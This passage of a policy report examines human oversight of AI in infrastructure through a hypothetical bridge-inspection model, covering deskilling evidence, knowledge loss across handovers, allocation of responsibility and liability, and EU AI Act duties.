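Recent measurements of skill loss from AI come from medicine, programming and online tasks, not from infrastructure. The best-known study covered colonoscopies in Poland. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that after AI became routine, doctors there working without it found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 22.4 per cent of procedures, down from 28.4 per cent.

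The decline may have other causes. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the study included only 19 doctors and that the before and after groups of patients differed in ways that affect detection. The number of adenomas per procedure did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that procedures had risen from 795 to 1,382, so a heavier workload could explain the result.

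*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 procedures by 13 doctors in Norway before, during and after a period with AI. The researchers counted the procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
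| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group was significantly better or worse after losing the AI than before getting it, but the trial was too small to rule out a moderate decline. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors' final rate runs from about 23 to 31 per cent. Most of the doctors had also used the AI for only about 100 procedures, whereas a bridge engineer might use a model for eight years.

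AI may even help people learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with AI later achieved better results than those who trained conventionally. The study was retrospective and covered only six doctors, so other differences between them could explain the result.

Randomised experiments give clearer evidence of short-term harm. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, had online volunteers solve fraction problems with or without a chatbot, then removed the chatbot without warning. In the better controlled of their two fraction experiments, people who had used the chatbot solved 71 per cent of the final problems, while those who had worked alone solved 77 per cent. The whole session took about 15 minutes.

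How people used the chatbot seems to matter. Those who mainly asked it for answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems, while those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent. The volunteers chose how to use it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. But *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. Later performance depended more on how much people had kept reasoning for themselves than on how often they had asked for help. *Brainrot* (2026) cites an experiment by Shen and Tamkin with 52 novice programmers, in which those with access to AI showed weaker understanding and debugging skills, especially if they had used it passively.

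Older research supports part of Bainbridge's argument. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) cites findings that unused cognitive skills decay faster than physical ones, and that pilots who rely on automation retain their manual control skills better than the cognitive skills that manual flight requires. Engineers who judge defects depend mostly on cognitive skills.

Infrastructure owners could measure how using AI affects their engineers' ability to make decisions without it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines the "skilling effect" as how well people decide without AI after a period of using it, minus how well they would have decided had they never used it. A negative value indicates a loss of skill. To measure this, several bridge owners could randomly assign engineers to work with or without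 a model for a year, then test them all without it. One drawback is that the group without the model would work more slowly.

### A century of handovers

The bridge's long life turns small losses into large ones. Suppose each engineer stays in the job for eight years and the provider replaces the model every 18 months. About 12 engineers and 67 versions of the model would then serve the bridge over its 100 years. More exactly, 12 engineers complete their terms and a 13th arrives in year 96, so there are 12 handovers. If each handover loses 5 per cent of the reasons behind past decisions, the share of the earliest reasons that survives is

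0.95¹² ≈ 0.54, or 54 per cent.

All these rates are invented. Changing them shows how much each one matters.

| Years in post | Loss per handover | Handovers | Earliest reasons that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5% | 12 | 54% |
| 4 | 5% | 24 | 29% |
| 16 | 5% | 6 | 74% |
| 8 | 10% | 12 | 28% |
| 8 | 2.5% | 12 | 74% |
| 8 | 1% | 12 | 89% |

Doubling the loss per handover does about as much damage as halving the time each engineer stays in post. In practice, the loss per handover matters most, because the owner can do more about it. Reducing it to 1 per cent would preserve 89 per cent of the earliest reasons. Longer service alone would achieve a similar result only if each engineer stayed for about 40 years.

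The calculation assumes that every reason is equally easy to lose and that nobody recovers a lost one. Later decisions pass through fewer handovers, so more of their reasons would survive. For example, 74 per cent of the reasons recorded in year 50 would survive.

Model changes affect these figures only if they erase reasons. That could happen if a new version renumbered the defects and some of the engineer's notes no longer matched the right crack. A loss of 1 per cent at each of the 66 changes would leave 52 per cent of the earliest reasons, even with perfect handovers between engineers.

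Frequent updates also interrupt the collection of evidence. In the earlier example, the owner needed 300 correct deferrals in a row before letting the model defer minor repairs by itself, and the model made 150 deferrals a year. If each version lasted 18 months, it would make only 225, so the owner would never reach the target unless some of the old evidence carried over to the next version.

### Fewer chances to reverse course

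The longer an owner relies on AI, the harder it may be to stop. In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) expect AI to replace human labour gradually in critical infrastructure. They warn that this will increase dependence on AI and leave people fewer opportunities to intervene in real time or reverse course. They compare this shift with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and exposed themselves to cyber threats that they still struggle to contain.

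AI also depends on infrastructure for electricity, water and telecommunications. If a grid operator relied on a remote AI system to restore power after a blackout, the blackout might also cut the operator's connection to the system.

As a general remedy, the Carnegie report recommends applying to AI the established practices for managing the risks of new technology, before AI is so embedded that changing course becomes prohibitively expensive. Pendleton and colleagues think the current wave of investment can pay for making infrastructure more resilient, but only for a limited time. They address their recommendations to US federal and state government, businesses and non-governmental bodies.

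Their warning is a forecast, but the bridge example shows how it could come true. In the model's second year, the owner can return to manual review by asking the same engineers to resume their old work. By the twentieth year, the owner may have cut the team from four engineers to one and stopped training replacements. *AI Debris* (2026) calls this lost expertise "capability debris" and warns that it does not return automatically when an organisation removes the AI.

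### Defences and their costs

Before a new version of the model goes live, the owner can run it alongside the old one on the latest inspection photographs. The engineer examines the defects that the two versions rank differently, and a named person approves the new version, limits its use or rejects it. If each approval takes 40 hours, the 67 versions will need 2,680 hours over the century. Skipping some versions would save time but could leave the owner with unsupported software. A provider's assurance that an update is minor isn't a good reason to skip the comparison, because even a small change can move a dangerous crack down the list.

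To test for drift, the owner can keep a set of photographs whose defects inspectors have confirmed by hand, withhold it from the provider, and test every version of the model on it. Old photographs can reveal changes in the model but not in the bridge. A model that no one has updated may pass every year while the concrete ages, so the owner must keep adding recent cases.

As with the inspection trial described earlier, such cases are expensive to collect, and one bridge may supply too few. Suppose the model normally catches 90 per cent of serious defects but catches only 16 of the 20 most recent. Even if the model had not declined, it would catch 16 or fewer about 13 per cent of the time. CISA recommends setting thresholds at which operators return to a system without AI, which saves them from debating what counts as a bad result after they have seen it.

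**Manual drills.** Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short time each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible. The bridge engineer could rank 600 photographs a year without the model. At a minute each, this would take ten hours a year, or 1,000 over the century. CISA recommends training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as vibration readings or their own senses. Simulators cannot reproduce faults nobody has foreseen, so Bainbridge advised teaching general strategies rather than specific responses. Aviation and nuclear regulators already encourage or require recent practice, but nobody knows how much practice a bridge engineer needs.

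In a structured handover, a departing engineer could spend four weeks with her successor, visiting the most serious deferred defects and explaining why each repair can wait. The successor would then explain the decisions back to her, which would expose gaps that a signed checklist could miss. Twelve such overlaps would take 48 weeks of an engineer's time, or about 1,800 hours. If they halved the loss per handover, 74 per cent of the reasons for the earliest decisions would survive instead of 54 per cent. If the bridge is sold, the two owners' staff need a similar overlap, which the seller should agree to before completing the sale.

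On these invented figures, the approvals, drills and handovers would take about 55 hours a year. That seems modest for a major bridge, but it excludes the hands-on inspections and any higher price for the software.

**Contract terms for supplier exit.** In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI* (2026), Robert M. Lee, head of the industrial cybersecurity company Dragos, asks what would happen if an AI application became unavailable overnight. He advises organisations to seek continuity commitments from suppliers and keep the ability to work without AI. CISA also advises operators to ask whether a product can run on their own premises without a constant connection to the supplier, and to control when its AI features are switched on or off.

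The owner could also negotiate a notice period, the right to export its data and permission to keep using the last version of the software. These terms may raise the price. A bankrupt provider may be unable to honour them, so an independent third party should hold a copy of the software. The owner would still need people who can run that copy and keep it secure.

People can approve each new version of the AI model without ever asking whether the bridge still needs it. The owner could make permission to use the model expire after five years unless a named manager renews it. A review before each renewal would compare the model with engineers working alone and with newer tools, and check whether the owner could still manage without it. This review should take place well before the supplier's contract expires, so that the owner can realistically stop using the model. If permission expires, engineers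 must have enough time to review the photographs themselves.

### Using AI to preserve knowledge

AI could also reduce some losses from staff turnover. A new engineer may not know that a colleague investigated the same crack 30 years earlier, but an AI assistant could find the old inspection report in seconds. If it recovered half the reasons that would otherwise be lost at each handover, it would have the same effect as the four-week overlaps in the example above. The defect model may also preserve some expertise, because it was trained on photographs labelled by experienced engineers. The Norwegian trial suggests that less experienced staff can benefit most from such help.

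Some nuclear operators already give their staff generative AI tools. Verma and Williams mention ChatOPG, which Ontario Power Generation developed with Microsoft. They warn that people in the industry often use generative AI in poorly documented ways, and that the tools could affect their rigour and attention to detail.

An AI assistant can only retrieve reasons that someone recorded. It may also produce a plausible explanation that no engineer gave, which could be worse than no explanation because the new engineer would have less reason to investigate. The assistant should therefore show the original note beside every answer and leave the answer blank if it finds no note. The departing engineer can record her reasons in her own words, including any doubts, while she still remembers them.

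## Who is responsible when a person approves an AI's proposal?

Suppose the bridge engineer accepts the model's low ranking of a crack and defers the repair for two years. During that time, concrete falls from the bridge and injures a driver. The question "Who was responsible?" could mean any of four things.

Causal responsibility covers everything that contributed to the injury, including the salt that corroded the steel, the model's ranking and the engineer's approval. Moral blame is narrower, because it normally requires that a person could have known about the danger and done something about it. Legal liability is an obligation to pay compensation or accept a penalty, and it can fall on people who did nothing wrong. For instance, an employer usually has to pay for an employee's negligence. The duty to give an account is an obligation to explain a decision to someone entitled to ask, such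 as a regulator. The engineer has this duty even if her decision was sound.

After an accident, an engineer who approved an AI's proposal may owe an explanation and her employer may owe compensation, even if nobody deserves blame. Some disagreements about AI arise because one person is talking about blame and another about who should answer questions. Engineers, an accident researcher and financial regulators have each given a different answer to the question of who is responsible.

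### The professional who approves

In engineering, the professional who approves work is traditionally fully responsible for it. In the United States, state licensing laws require a licensed engineer to be in "responsible charge" of engineering work, which broadly means controlling it directly and supervising it personally. The engineer signs and seals the final documents, and so vouches for the work, including any done by assistants or software. Engineers who seal work they have not supervised or properly reviewed can lose their licences.

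People who hold this view see an AI model as another tool. *Artificial Intelligence in Mechanical Engineering* (Cunha, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI should not replace engineering judgement. *The Engineer's Dilemma* (Naser, 2025), a review of how the law might treat machine learning in construction, holds that engineers are still ultimately responsible for checking a model's inputs and outputs against established safety margins.

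The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) applied the same principle to AI in a professional standard that took effect in March 2026. According to a summary by the law firm CMS, *RICS introduces mandatory AI standard for surveyors* (2026), surveyors must decide in writing whether they can reasonably use any AI output that materially affects their service. A named, qualified surveyor prepares or supervises this decision and accepts responsibility for using the output.

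Under this approach, clients and the public know whom to ask, and the professional has a personal reason to refuse a bad proposal. It also prevents an engineer from blaming the software for a decision that she could have checked. But her signature is supposed to have value because responsible charge includes control. If the bridge engineer signs 400 deferrals in an afternoon without opening the photographs, she does not meet that standard.

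High volumes make such control difficult. The RICS standard requires firms that automate outputs or produce them in bulk to check random samples, so clients may receive some outputs that no one has looked at. For those outputs, the surveyor is vouching for the process, which depends on the firm's choices about software, staff and time.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the human operator closest to an automated system's failure can similarly absorb the blame, despite having had only limited control. But this protects the technology at the operator's expense.

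One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the operators believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. No instrument showed them the water level directly, so they inferred it from another tank, which remained full. Managers had known for weeks about problems with a clogged pipe but had not shut down the reactor. Even so, within two weeks a newspaper headline blamed the accident primarily on human error.

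In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. A pilot raised the nose when he needed to lower it, and all 228 people on board died. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but this aircraft still had the old ones. Under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. The rules did not cover failures in the interaction between pilot and autopilot, so officially such a failure could only be the pilot's.

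Elish does not deny that these operators made serious mistakes, and acknowledges that automation has made flying much safer. The argument is about whom the public blames, particularly in the United States, rather than who is legally liable. A few well-known accidents cannot show how often operators receive too much blame.

One counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of a software error. The press blamed the computer and patients sued the manufacturer. Elish notes that the technicians could learn of the malfunction only from patients who felt pain. The accidents also became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault. Elish expects moral crumple zones to form mainly right after a highly publicised accident, before such an investigation.

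A bridge collapse would be this kind of accident. Reporters could learn within a day that an engineer had deferred the repair, but investigators might need months to discover that the model underrated cracks beside bearings, or that the owner had allowed her only seconds to review each photograph.

The bridge engineer may have more time than the Air France pilots, who had less than five minutes. If she had five working days, a clear photograph and the authority to order a site visit, but approved the deferral without looking, blaming her would be fair. The system would record the same click if she had lacked the time, evidence or authority to do better, so investigators have to establish what she could see and do before they judge her.

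### The organisation and its senior managers

Financial regulators have moved towards holding organisations and their leaders responsible. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported in May that executives of the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, considered overall accountability more important than having a human in the loop. According to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, said a month later that relying on a person for every action by an AI agent was "unlikely to be realistic".

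The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report from June, recommends voluntary practices. Boards and senior managers would set the overall approach and provide enough skilled staff, and organisations would record who is accountable for each use of AI. The same division of responsibility makes sense for infrastructure, because senior managers choose the model, decide how many engineers will check it and set the repair budget. The bridge engineer who approves a proposal may control none of these.

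Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports that the Financial Stability Board (FSB) published final guidance in October calling for more intensive human oversight of higher-risk uses. The FSB says firms should set clear triggers for when an AI agent must ask a person. It also dropped a recommendation to treat AI as "synthetic employees", warning that agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. Under this guidance, an organisation is responsible for deciding which actions need approval, and people still approve the riskiest ones.

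Company law offers some precedent for holding senior leaders responsible. Naser cites Delaware court decisions under which directors can be personally liable if they set up no system of oversight, or set one up and fail to monitor it. But directors owe that duty to the company, so although it may help shareholders recover losses, it does not by itself give the injured driver a claim.

It can be unclear what senior managers must do to meet their responsibilities. Rundle (2026), in *AI exposes senior management accountability gap*, argues that findings on AI published by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority reveal little about what the regulator expects. A director in charge of 900 bridges also cannot examine each crack. If the director lacks the knowledge or power to stop the model, he or she could become a moral crumple zone too.

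In the invented bridge example, the fairest arrangement combines the engineering and financial approaches. The engineer should be responsible for the judgements she had a real opportunity to make, and senior managers should be responsible for the conditions in which she made them. Elish's argument is a reason to examine those conditions before blaming anyone.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that sometimes nobody can fairly be blamed for what a learning machine does. People are normally responsible for a machine only if they know enough about its behaviour and can control it. If an ordinary machine fails while the operator follows the instructions, responsibility passes to the manufacturer, who determined how it would behave. But a learning machine's behaviour also depends on its data and experience, so neither the manufacturer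 nor the operator can fully predict it. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot fill.

The bridge model does not learn between updates, but a similar problem remains. Its developers did not write a rule for each type of crack, and they cannot say in advance which unusual crack it will misjudge.

They can still predict that it will make errors. An owner who has measured the miss rate, as in the earlier inspection example, knows that some serious defects will be missed, though not which ones. The owner can therefore be responsible for relying on the inspection without another safeguard, even if nobody could have predicted the particular error. This narrows Matthias's gap considerably, but the gap remains where nobody could have estimated the error rate.

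Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for keeping people responsible in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts of its surroundings. The second, tracing, requires a link between the outcome and at least one person involved in the system's design or use who understands what it can do and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

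Tracking applies to the people and the machine together. Engineers care whether a crack threatens the structure, whereas the model may respond mainly to the crack's visible size. It could therefore give a low rank to a short but dangerous crack beside a bearing. The arrangement still satisfies tracking if the engineer reliably sees such cracks and moves them up the list, but not if the cut-off hides them from her.

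The owner could test this with pairs of cases that differ in one important fact. Two photographs might show identical cracks, one beside a bearing and the other in a decorative panel. Another pair could differ only in whether heavy lorries will soon use the bridge. If the final decision is the same for both cases in a pair, the process isn't taking that fact into account.

The tracing condition is harder to satisfy because the necessary knowledge may be spread among several people. The provider's developer knows that the model was trained on few concrete bridges, but the developer has never heard of this one. The engineer knows the bridge but not the training data, and the manager who bought the software may know neither. The owner could meet the condition by training the engineer in the model's weaknesses and giving her the authority to reject its rankings.

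Technical records do not solve this problem by themselves. When a certifier questioned the AI-designed wind-turbine platform described earlier, Yu and colleagues could trace each query to the computational step that had produced the result, which made the queries much quicker to answer. But tracing only links an output to a calculation, and a person must still understand that calculation well enough to take responsibility for it.

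An engineer may meet both conditions when she approves a deferral in year 29, then retire in year 30. Her decision remains traceable to her, but if her successor doesn't understand the model, nobody working on the bridge meets the tracing condition for the next decision. The conditions also don't specify how much understanding is enough or who should pay for an injury.

### How negligence law would judge the engineer

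A person who sues for negligence must generally show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to meet the required standard, and caused harm as a result. As Naser explains, US courts compare an engineer with a reasonably prudent engineer in similar circumstances. This standard does not require her to be right every time, but following a model does not excuse her from meeting it. For example, if she approves a repair design that breaks a mandatory safety rule, she cannot defend her approval by saying that the software recommended the design.

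Naser describes the case law on machine learning in engineering as limited, so Naser reasons from established doctrine and cases in other fields. Any account of how a court would treat the bridge engineer is therefore partly a prediction, and the details vary between countries.

A court would probably ask whether the engineer should have foreseen the model's error. If the provider's documents warned that the training data came mainly from steel bridges, she had reason to expect mistakes on concrete bridges. If the provider concealed this, her position would be stronger and the provider's weaker. An unprecedented combination of events could reduce or remove her liability, because no reasonable engineer would have anticipated it.

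Whether the AI had been validated would also matter. Naser recommends independent checks like those engineers apply to finite element software, which calculates stresses by dividing a structure into many small pieces. For the bridge, the comparisons with hands-on inspections described earlier would serve as these checks. Courts can order the parties to produce validation studies and even source code, so an engineer who never asked for such evidence might have to explain why.

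Professional rules can define the expected conduct more specifically. CMS says judges will probably take the RICS standard into account. A surveyor who relied on an AI output without making the required written decision could therefore find it harder to show reasonable care.

The injured driver would also have to prove causation. Suppose the engineer spent two seconds on a photograph, but the crack was so faint that a careful engineer would have deferred the repair too. Her carelessness would then have made no difference to the outcome. The limits on human detection described earlier could therefore have the uncomfortable effect of helping a careless reviewer avoid liability.

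An engineer might also be at fault for refusing to use a good model. Naser mentions the risk of ignoring proven models only briefly, and describes the consequences as technical rather than legal. A US appeals court dealt with a similar question in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), when it held the owners of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their crews had missed the weather warnings. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time, but the court held that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a useful device.

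By analogy, a bridge engineer might have to justify working without a model that was cheap, widely available and proven to find more of the dangerous defects. The evidence does not yet support such a general duty, because few trials measure what engineers and models miss together on real structures. This could change. Naser points out that finite element methods were also once considered cutting-edge and courts now treat them as standard practice.

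The provider could be strictly liable for a defect if a court treats its software as a product sold to many customers. The injured person would then not have to prove negligence. An engineering firm that adapts a model for its own projects is more likely to face a negligence claim, because it provides a service. Naser notes that the boundary between product and service is blurred for such software. If the provider and the engineering firm are both at fault, a court may divide the damages between them.

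### One failure and six parties

Failures often have several causes. Suppose a beam beside a bearing breaks in the bridge's 31st year and injures a driver. The designer had placed a drain where it dripped salt water onto the beam. The contractor had covered the steel with 25 millimetres of concrete rather than the specified 40, so the steel rusted sooner. In year 29, the model ranked the resulting crack low and the engineer deferred the repair. The owner then leased the bridge to an operating company, which admitted heavier lorries without checking the list of deferred repairs.

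The last column gives contract terms that might appear in such a case.

| Party | What it controlled | What it did not control | What its contract might provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | Position of the drain | Later maintenance and traffic | A limit on damages |
| Contractor | Thickness of the concrete | Position of the drain | An end to its repair obligations after 12 years |
| AI provider | Training data, testing and warnings | How much time the engineer had | A limit of one year's fees, and a duty on the user to check every output |
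| Owner | Choice of model, staffing and budget | The provider's training methods | A transfer of future claims to the operating company |
| Approving engineer | The decision to defer, within the time allowed | Training data, staffing and later traffic | A promise by her employer to cover claims against her |
| Later operator | Vehicle weights from the start of the lease | Design, construction and the original deferral | Acceptance of the bridge in its existing condition |

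The provider's contract requires the engineer to check every output, which can shift liability to her without giving her more control. In the earlier example, she would have 20 hours to check 6,000 photographs, or 12 seconds for each. The clause doesn't give her more time or access to the training data. It only lets the provider argue that someone else should have caught the mistake.

The limit on damages has a similar effect. Suppose a court sets the driver's loss at £3 million and attributes a quarter of it, £750,000, to the provider. If the owner has paid the driver and can recover only one year's fees of £60,000 from the provider, the owner bears the other £690,000 of that share. The provider still decides how to train the model, but pays only 8 per cent of its share of the loss when that training is inadequate.

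Such terms would not normally prevent the driver from making a direct claim against the provider, because the driver never signed the contract. Naser adds that courts typically refuse to enforce terms that completely absolve a professional of gross negligence or wilful misconduct. However, the legal time limits for claims against the designer and contractor could have expired long before year 31.

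An owner negotiating a contract could ask that any party taking on liability also be given matching control. A provider that wants the owner to pay for errors could share its test results, disclose known weaknesses and give the owner the right to refuse an update. The operating company could insist on inspecting the deferred defects before accepting liability for them.

### A responsibility table

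Several parties can share blame or liability for one failure. Sharing the duty to explain a decision is riskier, because each person may assume that another is paying attention. The owner can avoid this by making one person accountable for each decision and recording that person's name and post. The accountable person must explain the decision and make sure someone corrects any mistake, but does not have to take all the blame.

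| Decision | Accountable person | Authority the person needs |
|---|---|---|
| Release a new version of the model | Provider's head of engineering | Delay the release |
| Use the model on the bridge | Owner's asset director | End the contract and pay for manual review |
| Put a new version into service | Asset manager | Keep the old version or switch the model off |
| Set the cut-off below which defects stay hidden | Chief engineer | Change it without the provider's consent |
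| Set the staff and hours for review | Maintenance director | Move money from other work |
| Defer a repair to a load-bearing part | Bridge engineer | Order a site visit or reject the model's rank |
| Admit heavier vehicles | Chief engineer | Refuse until engineers have checked the deferred repairs |

If the person named lacks the authority listed in the right-hand column, the owner should grant it or name someone who has it. Otherwise the table would create the moral crumple zones that Elish describes.

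The outgoing holder should keep the role until a successor has reviewed the open decisions with them and then accepted the role in writing. If the holder dies or leaves suddenly, the role passes immediately to their manager, who has 30 days to appoint a successor. Before a transfer of the bridge takes effect, the new owner or operator must name a person for every decision it is taking over.

A successor becomes responsible for leaving earlier decisions in force, though not for having made them. A new bridge engineer could have one week to review the most serious decisions to defer repairs and 90 days to confirm or reverse the rest. Reviewing 120 such decisions at 20 minutes each would take her 40 hours, and the maintenance director has to make that time available.

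## What do laws and professional rules require?

Human oversight of AI in infrastructure falls under various laws and professional rules. Which ones bind the engineer on the hypothetical bridge depends on her country, the kind of asset and her profession. The European Union's AI Act contains the most detailed duties on AI itself. Older rules for buildings, reactors and power grids specify who must control safety decisions and what records the owner must keep, though most don't mention AI.

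### Oversight duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's main oversight duties apply to "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category that includes some uses in infrastructure. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Providers can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting.

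According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the system must enable its overseers to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The right-hand column applies each duty to the bridge.

| What overseers must be able to do | What it could mean on the bridge |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and watch for faults | The provider discloses that it trained the model mainly on steel bridges |
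| Remain aware of automation bias | Training includes photographs that the model has misjudged |
| Interpret the output correctly | The screen explains that a score of 30 is not a 30 per cent chance of failure |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system | The engineer's correction reaches the contractor's work order |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | The list of urgent repairs remains usable after the engineer switches off the model |

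For remote biometric identification, such as finding a known face in camera footage, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The Act does not require a second approver for infrastructure, so a bridge owner that wants two signatures on a decision to defer a beam repair has to make that rule itself.

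The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out deployers' own duties. If the bridge model were high-risk, the owner, as its deployer, would have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It would have to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the model and ensure that any input data it controlled was relevant and sufficiently representative. If the owner had reason to think the model presented a risk even when used as instructed, it would have to suspend use of the model and alert the provider and the authorities. It would also have to report any serious incident immediately.

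The word "support" could matter a great deal, because an engineer who has 12 seconds for each photograph arguably lacks the necessary support, however good her training. But the Article sets no minimum time and no limit on the number of cases per overseer, so a regulator would have to argue the point case by case.

### Logs and documents

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify dangerous situations and substantial modifications, and monitor the system after its release.

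The Act lists minimum contents for these logs only for remote biometric identification. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which reference database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. The duty to log who verified a result therefore does not extend to infrastructure, and a bridge model could comply with Article 12 without recording the engineer's name. An owner who wants a decision record has to create one separately.

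Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the deployer to keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. For a bridge, six months would often be too short. If the engineer deferred a repair for two years, it would hardly be appropriate for the owner to delete the log after six months, before anyone could tell whether the decision was sound.

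Under Article 18, the provider must keep its technical documentation, quality-management documents and declaration of conformity available to the authorities for ten years after placing the system on the market. Member states decide how these documents stay available if the provider goes bankrupt. The documents describe how the provider built and tested the system, so they would not show why an engineer deferred a particular repair.

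Breaching these duties can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

### When the duties apply

None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They will now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products regulated by the other EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

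The EU's Official Journal, the authoritative source, dates the amending regulation 8 July 2026. It published the text on 24 July, and the regulation entered into force on 27 July. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, instead gives 29 May 2026 as the adoption date, while a European Parliament text (2026) dates Parliament's vote to 16 June.

The EU postponed the duties partly because the technical standards were late. If a provider follows a "harmonised standard" published in the Official Journal, its system is legally presumed to meet the matching requirement. The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for such standards in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and their first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026. The rest were still in development that month. They include one on human oversight,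 according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

Standards for AI logging are further along than those for most other subjects. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported in June that the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft. The European counterpart, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went out to national members for comment in May.

To save time, CEN and CENELEC may skip the final vote on a draft standard that receives enough support at the comment stage. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that they then leave any comments for the next version. A provider could therefore build its oversight features around a standard that experts have already asked the two bodies to change.

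### Which infrastructure the Act covers

Point 2 of Annex III to the AI Act, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, covers AI systems intended as safety components in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity, or in the "management and operation" of road traffic and critical digital infrastructure. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls this "a narrow gateway".

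The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interprets point 2 even more narrowly, so that a system is high-risk under it only if its user is an organisation that a member state has formally identified as critical under a 2022 directive on resilience. Two owners could therefore use the same model on similar bridges, and only one would have duties under Article 26. The guidelines are not binding, as the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) states, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

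The draft also excludes AI used as a safety component in nuclear energy production, because separate treaties and laws cover it. AI in the purely electrical parts of a nuclear plant could still be in scope.

Railways and aircraft belong to a group of products in Annex I for which the Act leaves most requirements to sector laws. Article 14 does not apply to them directly, though lawmakers are supposed to add equivalent requirements to those laws. The July amendment moved machinery into the same group and required the Commission to add AI requirements to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028.

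#### Is the bridge model a safety component?

The amended Act defines a safety component as one intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or one whose failure endangers them. It excludes systems that serve only non-safety purposes such as convenience, efficiency or performance. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives examples from the draft guidelines, including AI that recognises heavy objects on vulnerable bridges, because an undetected overload could cause a collapse.

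Inspection models are harder to classify. The draft guidelines count AI that detects worn parts as a safety component if skipping the maintenance could directly endanger people. Yet they exclude predictive maintenance on roads when it is only one of several precautions. The bridge's ranking model fits both descriptions.

The answer seems to depend on what else protects the bridge. If engineers also do regular hands-on inspections that would find defects the model missed, the owner can argue that the model is one precaution among several. If the ranking determines which defects anyone examines, a missed crack may go unseen until the concrete falls. The model's failure would then endanger people, which is enough to meet the amended definition. An owner who cancelled the hands-on inspections could therefore make an exempt model high-risk.

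A provider may still avoid the high-risk category by documenting that a listed system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does preparatory work for a human assessment. The provider must register the system and show authorities the documentation on request. Evidence that reviewers tend to follow AI output weakens the case for treating a defect ranking as preparatory, even if an engineer reviews it.

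#### Warnings for grid operators

The Commission's grid examples are hard to reconcile. AI that detects anomalies to support decisions about grid stability is in scope, but AI that warns the control room of an impending outage is not, on the grounds that the operator decides what to do and that a mistaken warning causes no outage.

That reasoning covers false alarms but not missed alarms, such as those at FirstEnergy in 2003. It also means, oddly, that having a person in the loop helps to exempt the software from rules that would require that person to have training, authority and support. A grid owner would be wise to apply Article 26 to its warning systems anyway.

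#### Design and construction

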